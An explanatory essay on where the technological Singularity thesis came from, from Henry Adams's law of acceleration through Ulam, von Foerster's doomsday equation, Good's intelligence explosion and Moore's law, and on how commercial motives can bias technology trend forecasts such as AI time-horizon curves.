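# Where the idea of a technological Singularity came from, and how commercial motives affect technology trend analysis

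## What the Singularity thesis claims, and how a motive can affect a forecast

The technological Singularity is a supposed future point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change so fast, or in such strange directions, that people can no longer follow or foresee events. The Singularity thesis is the claim that this point is coming soon. Writers usually trace the idea to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which a colleague published in 1958, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it and predicted that the Singularity would arrive around 2045.

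The thesis is partly a forecast, and forecasts of this kind now have financial stakes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that large bets on AI infrastructure depend on how quickly AI advances. A person who publishes a curve of AI progress may therefore gain or lose money depending on whether others believe it.

### Three versions of the thesis

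Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the word "singularity" and sorted most of the discussion into three groups: accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made the same division in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), where he gave each version a modest core claim and a strong claim.

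The core claim of the accelerating-change version is that advances in technology speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision. Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

Vinge's version concerns the limit to prediction. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and produce a future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do, so the world after superhuman intelligence is wholly unpredictable. The argument uses a comparison with chess, in which a person would have to play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

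The intelligence explosion is Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, and so on. The core claim is only that each improvement helps produce further improvements. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The core claim does not guarantee this. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that if each generation gains half as much as the one before, the machine can improve itself forever without ever more than doubling its intelligence. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes cases by what AI would have to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or chip production as well.

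The core claims support one another but, as Yudkowsky noted, the strong claims do not. Anyone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the world of 2099 is predicting something that is unpredictable according to Vinge's version. They also assume that chips will keep improving at a human pace after machines have taken over the design work. So evidence for one version is not necessarily evidence for another. A good record of predicting when new products will appear would support the strong claim about accelerating change, but would have no bearing on whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

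Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity in all careful accounts of the Singularity. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the first two but sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier leaps in complexity, so on his view most of the forecast comes true without a Singularity.

### Three growth curves

Much of the argument turns on the shape of a curve. Take some quantity x that starts at 1, with t counted in years.

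A quantity that grows exponentially grows at a rate proportional to its size, so its doubling time is constant. If it starts from 1 and doubles every two years, the formula is x = 2^(t/2), where t is in years. The quantity reaches 2 after two years, 4 after four and 8 after six. After a century it is about a quadrillion (10^15), which is enormous but still finite.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. This happens, for example, when the growth rate is proportional to the square of the quantity, as in the formula x = 4/(4 − t), with t in years. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is exactly 4. At year 4 the formula divides by zero, which is a mathematical singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes these doubling times from a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray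 Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they design, so each doubling of chip speed halves the wait for the next.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 and the same early pace as the exponential example, the formula is x = 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t/2)).

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
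| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.78 |
| 3.5 | 3.36 | 8 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value | 3.88 |
| 8 | 16 | – | 13.9 |
| 12 | 64 | – | 39.3 |
| 20 | 1,024 | – | 91.2 |

Only the hyperbolic column contains a singularity. Walsh's first quibble with the thesis is that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth, and an exponential curve has a finite slope at every date. The "knee" where such a curve seems to turn vertical depends on the chart's scale.

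Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord shows that a quantity x growing at a rate proportional to x log x eventually grows larger than any exponential but is still finite at every date. He also shows that improvement in discrete rounds reaches a singularity only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If building a new AI system always takes at least a month, the value stays finite at every date, however large the gain per round.

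Human population is the standard example. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbola to it that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date he meant mostly as a joke. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was* explains that people cannot double their numbers more than once a generation. Falling fertility pulled growth below the trend long before that date. Sandberg does not think such failures make hyperbolic models useless. They can fit well for a time, and the date when they reach infinity marks a point before which something outside the model must take over.

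Telling exponential from logistic growth is harder, because the two curves are almost identical early on. In the table they differ by 3 percent after four years, and few measurements of technology are precise enough to detect that. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found that the models' time horizon was growing exponentially. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, had already passed on 6 June 2025. They did not offer this as a firm forecast, and said that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

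Later data went against their simple curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the original estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) of 94 and 138 minutes for leading models released shortly before and after that June imply a ceiling below five hours. By March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that interval is above the implied ceiling. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Cotra's figure contradicts that ceiling but does not rule out higher ones, since a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling will fit any exponential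 series. Similarly, Ord concludes that returns over a finite period cannot show whether a process will explode.

### Origin, benefit and truth

When the data fit more than one curve, the forecaster has to use judgement to choose one, and a motive can influence that choice. Whether the Singularity thesis is true, however, depends on what machines turn out to do, not on the forecaster's motives. Where the idea came from and who gains from it are separate questions, the first for historians and the second to be answered by looking at contracts, shareholdings and careers.

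The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. Eden describes critics who mock the thesis as another apocalyptic fantasy drawn from "mysticism, fiction, cults, and commercial interests". Yudkowsky complained of readers who hear about the idea third-hand and dismiss it as "geek religion". The thesis could still be correct even if both descriptions of its history were fair. Accepting a claim because of its origin is the same mistake. Von Neumann's genius is not evidence that a Singularity is coming, and an inventor's practical need for good forecasts does not make the forecasts good.

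A forecaster's motive affects how much weight a forecast deserves. Suppose a disinterested analyst announces "human-level AI within ten years" in 80 percent of cases where it is true and 20 percent of cases where it is false. A listener who thought the claim 50 percent likely should now think it 80 percent likely. Another analyst, who sells shares in an AI fund, makes the same announcement in 95 percent of cases where it is true and 80 percent of cases where it is false. This analyst's announcement should raise the listener's estimate only to 54 percent. The motive removes most of the announcement's value as evidence, but it doesn't lower the estimate below 50 percent, so it is no reason to believe the opposite.

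The discount applies to whatever the listener takes on trust. If the fund seller publishes the data and the method, anybody can rerun the calculation, and the arithmetic is as good as a disinterested person's. The listener still has to trust the choices the seller made before doing the arithmetic, so those choices need closer checking when the forecaster stands to gain.

### From interest to forecast without a false statement

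Here, a commercial interest means money, customers, investment or paid standing that a forecaster gains if others believe the forecast. It can alter a trend analysis in at least five ways, none of which requires the forecaster to lie. The companies and people in the examples are invented.

A motive can affect a forecast through the choice of measure. For example, a translation company might find that its software gets 8 percent of words wrong in the first year, then 4, 2 and 1 percent in the next three. Its accuracy rises from 92 to 96, 98 and 99 percent, which makes a curve that flattens out. But the average number of words between errors doubles each year, from 12.5 to 25, 50 and 100, which makes an exponential curve. The sales department prints the second chart because it makes the software's progress look faster.

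Real measures of AI have the same weakness. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's tasks and found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported from internal work, and found that the benchmark figures were 33 and 41 times as long. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, holds that no existing scale of AI capability has units of equal size, in which case "exponential progress" has no fixed meaning until someone picks a scale.

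A motive can also affect the choice of start and end dates. Suppose yearly orders for warehouse robots were 400,000 in 2019, 200,000 in 2021 and 800,000 in 2025. A robotics fund could start its chart in 2021 and report a doubling every two years, while a rival that has bet against robot makers could start in 2019 and report one doubling in six years. The start date can matter a great deal even without a commercial motive. METR's doubling time for the time horizon is 196 days counted from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Extended for two years, those rates multiply the horizon by about 13, 48 and 300. Forecasters can address this problem by reporting results for several start dates, as METR did. The treatment of human completion times matters less. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the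 doubling time changed by less than 10 percent.

A motive can also affect which results a forecaster publishes. Suppose a consultancy that sells advice on automation builds five models of when driverless lorries will outnumber lorries with drivers. The models give 2029, 2033, 2038, 2046 and "not this century". The consultancy publishes only the 2029 model, with its full code and all its assumptions. A reader could check everything published without learning that the other four models exist.

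A forecast can be worded so vaguely that it can't be proved wrong. For example, the founder of a medical AI company might tell investors that machines "will begin to transform diagnosis by around 2030". Almost any new use of diagnostic software in a hospital between 2027 and 2033 would fit that claim. If the founder instead predicted that software would read half of all chest X-rays in Germany without a radiologist by the end of 2030, someone could check the forecast by counting those X-rays.

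In the last route, a motive affects which forecasts people hear, while the forecasts themselves stay the same. Suppose forty analysts study when human-level AI will arrive, and ten of them sincerely expect it within a decade. A maker of AI servers sponsors a conference and invites those ten because their work seems the most relevant to its customers. The audience hears ten independent experts agree. No one has distorted an opinion, and checking any single talk more closely would find nothing wrong.

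Motives can push a forecast down as easily as up. A publisher of legal handbooks gains if law firms believe that machines will not draft contracts for another thirty years, and an AI company that fears regulation has reason to call its product ordinary software. People on every side are accused of having such motives. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who accused some of those who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would shield their companies from new competitors.

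Even when a forecaster has a proven stake, the stake may have shaped the forecast or the forecast may have led to the stake. Suppose one engineer studies chip trends, concludes that human-level AI is near, and puts her savings into AI shares. Another inherits the same shares and comes to the same conclusion over several years. Both now own the shares, publish the same forecast, and sincerely believe it. A correlation between stakes and optimism would not distinguish these cases. It would help to know whether the forecasters made their predictions before they had anything to gain, or changed them soon after their holdings changed.

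A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. When a forecast comes true partly because people planned and invested as if it would, its success is weak evidence that the forecaster had found a law of technology.

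## Historians and mathematicians on accelerating change, 1904 to 1965

The idea that technology is speeding up towards some kind of break is older than the electronic computer. Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who wrote down a "law of acceleration" in 1904. Most histories begin with a remark by von Neumann that was published decades later.

### Henry Adams and the coal curve

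Adams used coal to measure the progress of a whole society. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. This exponential growth amounts to a 64-fold increase. He also estimated that engines in 1900 got three to four times as much power from each ton as those in 1840, so the tonnage burned had grown only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. The choice of measure greatly affects a forecast, because over the twentieth century a ten-year doubling gives a thousandfold increase and a fifteen-year doubling gives a hundredfold one.

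Adams had weaker evidence for steamships and furnaces than for coal. He started with the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905, halved it once for each decade back to 1835, and declared the result, 234 horsepower, accurate enough for his purposes. He did not give the power of any actual ship of 1835, and a single measurement from 1905 cannot show a trend. He had no series of measurements for the heat of furnaces, and used coal's ten-year doubling time "for convenience".

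Adams also had no statistics for the years before about 1820. For that period, he wrote, "theory may assume what it likes", and he suggested a doubling every 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century. He then carried a single rate back to 1400. As an alternative, he proposed that the force of each century was the square of the force of the century before, and added that any other formula would do as well. His "law" therefore combined sixty years of rough data with guesses about the earlier centuries.

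Adams also extended the trend forwards. If progress continued at the rate since 1800, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control "unlimited power" and would think in ways that no earlier mind could imagine. The nineteenth century would look as childlike to that person as the fourth. One more generation of the trend, he thought, would require "a new social mind". This comes close to two versions of the Singularity thesis, accelerating change and the limit to prediction. However, Adams's new minds belong to people who have grown up with new sources of power, not to intelligent machines. He also accepted that the acceleration might end, writing that if the mind behaved like a plant, it must reach its limits of growth.

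### The rule of phase

Five years later Adams tried to date the break. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which he signed on 1 January 1909, appears in the posthumous collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He took the idea of a phase from the physical chemist Willard Gibbs. Ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and Adams proposed that human thought also passes abruptly from one phase to another. He placed a Religious Phase before 1600 and a Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would follow, and then an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether, which physicists of his day thought carried light.

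Adams calculated the dates by assuming a "law of squares", under which the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before, and each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years. The square root of 300 is about 17.3, which Adams rounded to 17.5, so the Electric Phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4, so the Ethereal Phase would end in 1921 and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities". Working backwards, he squared 300 and got 90,000 years for the Religious Phase.

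Adams knew that 1900 was a debatable end for the Mechanical Phase. If it ran until 2000, taking successive square roots would give the next two phases lengths of 20 and about 4.5 years, and the Ethereal Phase would last until about 2025. He called the difference to the last term negligible, but although its length barely changes, the series ends a century later.

Fisher and Severini report that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. The phrase comes from a separate calculation in Adams's essay and describes the whole twentieth century. His main date for the end was 1921, and he offered 2025 as an alternative for physicists who rejected his division of history.

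The square root of a length of time is not a length of time, so the result depends on the unit used, which makes all of these dates meaningless. If the phases are measured in months, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600 months, the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years, and the one after that lasts less than eight months.

| Unit of counting | Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of the series |
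|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 3,600 months | 5 years | 0.6 years | 1905 |
| Years | 300 years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 30 decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 3 centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

If a phase lasts time T and the unit of time is u, the rule makes the next phase last √(T × u), so the result depends as much on the unit as on the history. Someone who counted in months would have concluded that thought had reached its limit more than three years before Adams signed the essay.

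The rule also never reaches an end. If the series is continued in years, the phases last 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. They approach one year but never fall below it, so their total grows without limit. In the hyperbolic example above, by contrast, the waiting times shrink towards zero and add up to exactly four years. Adams got a final date only because he stopped at the Ethereal Phase, reasoning that thought about the ether was really thought about itself.

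It is hard to tell how much of this Adams believed. He left physicists to assign the real values, and he allowed that the result might be only a long stationary period. Shaddox notes in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge* that critics have not been receptive to the essay and that some think Adams did not mean it seriously.

Commercial motives don't seem to have influenced either text. Adams was a historian of independent means who had taught at Harvard and served as president of the American Historical Association. He had a hundred copies of the autobiography printed in 1906 and sent them to the people concerned for correction. In both texts he aimed to find laws of history resembling the laws of physics, and he had no known product or investment that depended on those laws.

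### One sentence by Ulam, and von Neumann's own essay

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and on early computers and who died in February 1957. The American Mathematical Society asked his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to write it. That December, Ulam (1957) wrote to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had a deadline to meet and had written the first draft "in haste".

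Later writers cite a single sentence from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

Ulam did not say when in their 25-year friendship the conversation took place. He gave no measurements, no date for the singularity and no mechanism that would bring it about, and he did not mention machines more intelligent than people. The phrase may not even be von Neumann's. Ulam put quotation marks around the preceding remark, about the changing interests of humanity, but not around this one, and wrote only that a conversation "centered on" the subject. Eden nevertheless credits von Neumann with forecasting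 that the singularity would arrive, which Ulam's sentence does not support.

Eden also thinks that the term comes from the physics of black holes. For two mathematicians in the 1950s, a likelier source is complex analysis, where "essential singularity" is a standard term. It means a point where, in any neighbourhood, however small, a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, rather than simply growing large. If they meant the phrase strictly, they were suggesting wild unpredictability, not infinite speed. This reading is tentative because it relies on one adjective in a recollection.

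Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam gave a clue to the technology von Neumann had in mind, reporting his strong belief that nuclear energy would change human society more than any earlier technological discovery. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War had been "amazingly correct", but that he had been wrong to expect another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

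Von Neumann's own essay, *Can we survive technology?* (1955), is better evidence of his views. He wrote it for the business magazine *Fortune*, as part of a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". According to The Free Press, it was the only article in the series without a cheerful tone.

Von Neumann observed that people's reaction times are fixed. They had therefore used faster technology to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, and their markets, armies and states had grown. For two centuries this expansion had absorbed the tensions that new technology created. But the Earth is finite, and by the mid-twentieth century there was little room left for expansion. He expected the resulting crisis to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980.

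Von Neumann argued that nuclear weapons, cheap nuclear energy, automation and deliberate control of the climate would all make the crisis worse, because their effects could reach any part of the planet. He thought banning the dangerous technologies would not work, since useful and harmful techniques are too closely connected to separate. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence.

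The essay and Ulam's sentence both describe acceleration and uncertainty about what follows. Von Neumann wrote that nobody could say how the crisis would end, and that most first guesses about the social effects of technology are wrong. In other respects the essay does not fit the Singularity thesis. In it, the crisis comes from growth reaching a limit rather than continuing without one. The computers he described had up to 10,000 vacuum tubes and were used for calculations and accounting, and he expected them to control factories. He did not suggest that they would outthink people. He also thought that humanity would probably come through "after varying amounts of trouble", so human affairs would continue.

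Some of his forecasts were much too early. He thought energy might be free "a few decades hence" and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a vast scale by about then.

Von Neumann had interests related to these subjects. He was on leave from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to serve on the US Atomic Energy Commission, where he worked on the technical and economic problems of reactors. Ulam's list of his advisory posts, which Ulam called incomplete, includes only government and military posts and omits his consulting for the computer maker IBM. As a reactor official, von Neumann had an institutional reason to expect cheap nuclear power, so that forecast deserves some skepticism. It is harder to see what he or IBM would have gained from the essay's main claim that technology was driving the world into a crisis.

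### A population formula that reaches infinity

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) described a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and they used the word. They started from the standard model of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth and produces a logistic curve. They argued that people might be different because they communicate. A larger human population can form larger coalitions against the hazards of nature, so an increase in numbers could raise the growth rate instead of lowering it.

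They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the size of the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k), and looked for the value of k that best fitted the historical record. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained k = 0.99. The total growth of the population is then proportional to N multiplied by N^(1/0.99), which is almost exactly N². The resulting curve is very close to a plain hyperbola:

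N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the formula, t is the year. For 1960 the denominator is about 64, which gives a population of 2.8 billion. The formula divides by zero at t = 2026.87, and the population it gives roughly doubles each time the number of years left until then halves.

The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the joke was the choice of day, which was von Foerster's birthday.

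The formula matched the real population well for about three decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that in 1994, halfway from publication to doomsday, the real population was slightly above the formula's prediction. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also found that the formula held until the 1990s. After that, the real population quickly fell behind. The formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025.

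For 1 July 2025, the formula gives a world population of 131 billion. The United Nations figure in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) is 8.23 billion. The UN projects 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83 percent a year, which implies about 8.33 billion on 13 November 2026, when the formula gives infinity. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower estimate of 8.2 billion for July. By the formula, the population would have passed 8.3 billion in 2004.

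The formula's predictions were accurate for thirty years, a better record than most technology forecasts have, but that accuracy gave no warning that the formula would fail. Von Foerster and his colleagues had reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last data point. That figure is correct in years since the birth of Christ, but the extrapolation was enormous in doublings, because their curve doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958 and infinitely many times in the next 69 years. They also ran the formula backwards and found that the first human being would have lived 200 billion years ago, which they cheerfully admitted was far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe.

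The three authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and the US National Institutes of Health paid for part of the study. Their stated purpose was to add fuel to the argument over population control. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady, and calculated that this would require roughly halving the birth rate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster never expected doomsday in 2026. But TIME magazine called the equations "earnest and scholarly" in 1960.

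None of the authors had a known commercial interest in the result, but they had a cause that an alarming date helped. They wrote that their opponents, the optimists about population growth, saw in it "a welcome expansion of their clientele", whether as buyers of baby goods, voters or believers.

### I. J. Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the discussion in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He argued from this definition, in a few lines, that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

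Good first had to assume that people can build an ultraintelligent machine. He thought they would probably do so within the twentieth century. They did not, but his argument doesn't depend on the date, so the missed date counts against his judgement of timing and not against the premise. A more serious objection is to the requirement that the machine surpass people in every intellectual activity, since intellectual abilities need not improve together. Computers beat the world chess champion before they could hold a conversation, and a machine might likewise surpass people in most activities but trail them in a few for a long time. Good could reply that his argument only requires the machine to be better than people at designing machines.

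Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human designer. Critics can answer that design is only partly intellectual. Engineers also build prototypes, run experiments and wait for factories to deliver parts, and a more intelligent designer would have to wait too. Ord showed that growth stays finite at every date if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. The objection is strongest for new chips and weakest for software, which a machine can rewrite and test without a factory.

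Good then inferred that the machine could design a machine better than itself, because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine and a better designer should be able to improve on their work. But his definition compares the machine with any single person, and no single person designs a modern computer. A machine could outdo each engineer and still fall short of the thousands of engineers, with their tools and accumulated knowledge, who produced it. A defender of Good would say that anyone who can run one such machine can run thousands of copies, which would restore the advantage. Whether it does depends on how much the machine costs to run and how well the copies work together.

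In the last step of Good's argument, the better machine designs one that is better still, and the process repeats. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The main objection to this step is diminishing returns. Each improvement may add less than the one before, as in Walsh's example of a machine that improves itself forever but never doubles its intelligence. Good didn't estimate how much a given increase in intelligence would add to the next design, so his argument shows that an explosion is possible but not that it is certain.

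Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His argument for an intelligence explosion gives no reason to expect this docility, because superior ability at design does not make a machine docile.

Good had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the war and later for British government cryptographers. By 1965 he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, a publicly funded computing centre. The paper appeared in an academic series, *Advances in Computers*, and much of it concerns how brains and artificial neural networks might represent meaning. Good also advocated building an ultraintelligent machine. He opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early, and a reader who agreed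 would have wanted to fund research like his. His best-known commercial work connected with the subject came after the paper, when he advised Stanley Kubrick on computers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

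## Moore's law, science fiction and robotics, 1965 to 1993

In April 1965, the year of Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, Gordon Moore published a four-page forecast about the cost of electronic components. He did not mention machine intelligence, but later writers used trends like his to predict when it would arrive. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared the falling price of computing with an estimate of the brain's computing power, and the novelist Vernor Vinge relied on Moravec when he dated the Singularity. As director of research at a Californian chip maker, Moore also stood to make money if readers believed his forecast, whereas Adams, von Foerster and Good had no obvious way to profit from theirs.

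### A sales pitch for the integrated circuit

Moore co-founded Fairchild Semiconductor and had run its research and development laboratory since 1959. For its 35th anniversary, the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to forecast the industry's next ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had already drawn the trend in an internal company paper, which became the article *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965).

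An integrated circuit combines many components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon. Few customers wanted one in 1965. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore recalled that the military was the main buyer, because an integrated circuit cost significantly more than the same circuit built from separate parts. Customers also doubted that anyone could make them in quantity. Only 10 to 20 percent of transistors came out working, and critics reasoned that a chip with eight transistors had a 0.2^8 chance of working, or about 1 in 400,000. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015), the chip engineer Chris Mack explained that the critics had wrongly treated the failures as independent. A single flaw in the silicon can ruin several neighbouring transistors at once, so putting them together on a chip adds much less risk than the critics calculated.

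Moore replied to the sceptics with an argument about cost. A simple chip costs about the same to make however many components it holds, so adding components spreads the cost. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose, with invented figures, that every chip costs $10 to make. If each chip has 10 components and 90 percent of the chips work, each working component costs $1.11. With 50 components and 60 percent working, the cost falls to 33 cents. With 200 components and 5 percent working, it rises to $1. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest at about 50 components per chip. He expected better manufacturing to raise that number to about 1,000 by 1970 and cut the cost per component to a tenth.

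Moore then drew a longer trend through five points, all from Fairchild. The first was a single transistor from 1959 and the last was a device with about 60 components that the company had not yet released. The points lay close to a line on which the number of components doubled every year, from 1 to 64 in six years. Ten more doublings gave 65,000 components in 1975. He called the rate "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term but saw no reason for it to change much in the next ten years.

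In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi points out that Moore had merged two arguments that lead to different forecasts, one about the cheapest design and one about chips Fairchild had made. Growth from 50 components to 1,000 in five years is a twentyfold increase. Another twentyfold increase gives 20,000 in 1975, less than a third of the figure Moore published.

Moore was open about wanting to persuade people. In a *Scientific American* interview, *Gordon E. Moore* (Gibbs, 1997), he said he had been "just making the pitch" that complex chips would become the cheapest way to buy components, and that the precision of the extrapolation hadn't mattered to that argument. According to the Computer History Museum, he originally wanted to interest customers in using more complex Fairchild circuits in their new systems. *Electronics* printed Moore's job title under the headline of his 1965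 article, so readers could see that he worked for a company that sold such chips.

There was reason to discount Moore's enthusiasm, but he also knew things that a disinterested outsider did not. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, notes that the last of Moore's five data points came from a product still in development. Moore told Mollick that his position put his knowledge of the industry "a year or two" ahead of most people's. People with a commercial interest in a technology often have inside knowledge of it, so a reader who rejects their forecasts because of that interest also loses the knowledge.

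People with a stake in chips also sometimes forecast too little growth. In 1964 executives from several chip companies made predictions on a conference panel. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on one wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore later combined the three forecasts and found that the whole industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Moore had thought Knowles's figure ridiculous, but the industry reached it. He had considered Haggerty the most perceptive of the three, but Haggerty had greatly underestimated demand.

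### The 1975 revision

Moore left Fairchild in 1968 to co-found Intel. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he reported that chip complexity had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and he broke the growth down by cause. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had increased component density about 32 times, which together account for a 640-fold increase. Sixteen annual doublings, however, give an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning mainly that engineers had learned to waste less space on the chip.

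Moore based his new forecast on this division. Intel was developing memory chips called charge-coupled devices, which left little wasted space between components. Once cleverness had run out, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines alone. Those two sources had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or one doubling about every 1.7 years. Moore rounded the contribution of cleverness to half of the total growth and forecast that, without it, the doubling time would be two years by about 1980.

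Tuomi objects that Moore got the factor of 100 by assuming that his law had held. The 1975 chip stored 16,384 bits, and Moore's chart showed it with about 32,000 components. Dividing 32,000 by 640 gives a factor of 50 for cleverness. Because Moore's calculation assumes annual doubling, it can't confirm that the doubling happened. But the same chart shows that his 1965 forecast was good. He had extrapolated a thousandfold increase from five data points and was off by a factor of two, or one doubling out of ten.

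Mollick found another weakness in the chart, which has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that no chip sold in those years came close to the limit of what was possible, so the omission made sense for a chart of that limit. But Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the data in *Science* and *Scientific American* in 1977 as a general history of chip complexity. Although the numbers were accurate, readers saw nearly twenty years of apparently unbroken growth. Mollick thinks these articles established the popular belief that the law was accurate, though he admits his evidence is circumstantial.

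The quantity that was supposed to double also changed. In 1965 it was the number of components on the cheapest design, and in 1975 it was the number on the most complex chip. Later writers applied the law to memory chips, processor speed and computing power per dollar, often with a doubling time of 18 months, which Moore said he had never given. Over ten years, doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months multiply a quantity by about 1,000, 100 and 32. Tuomi concludes that the law was never valid and only seemed so because people could choose the version that fitted. He is right about the popular versions, but the original forecast was specific enough to check, and it came close.

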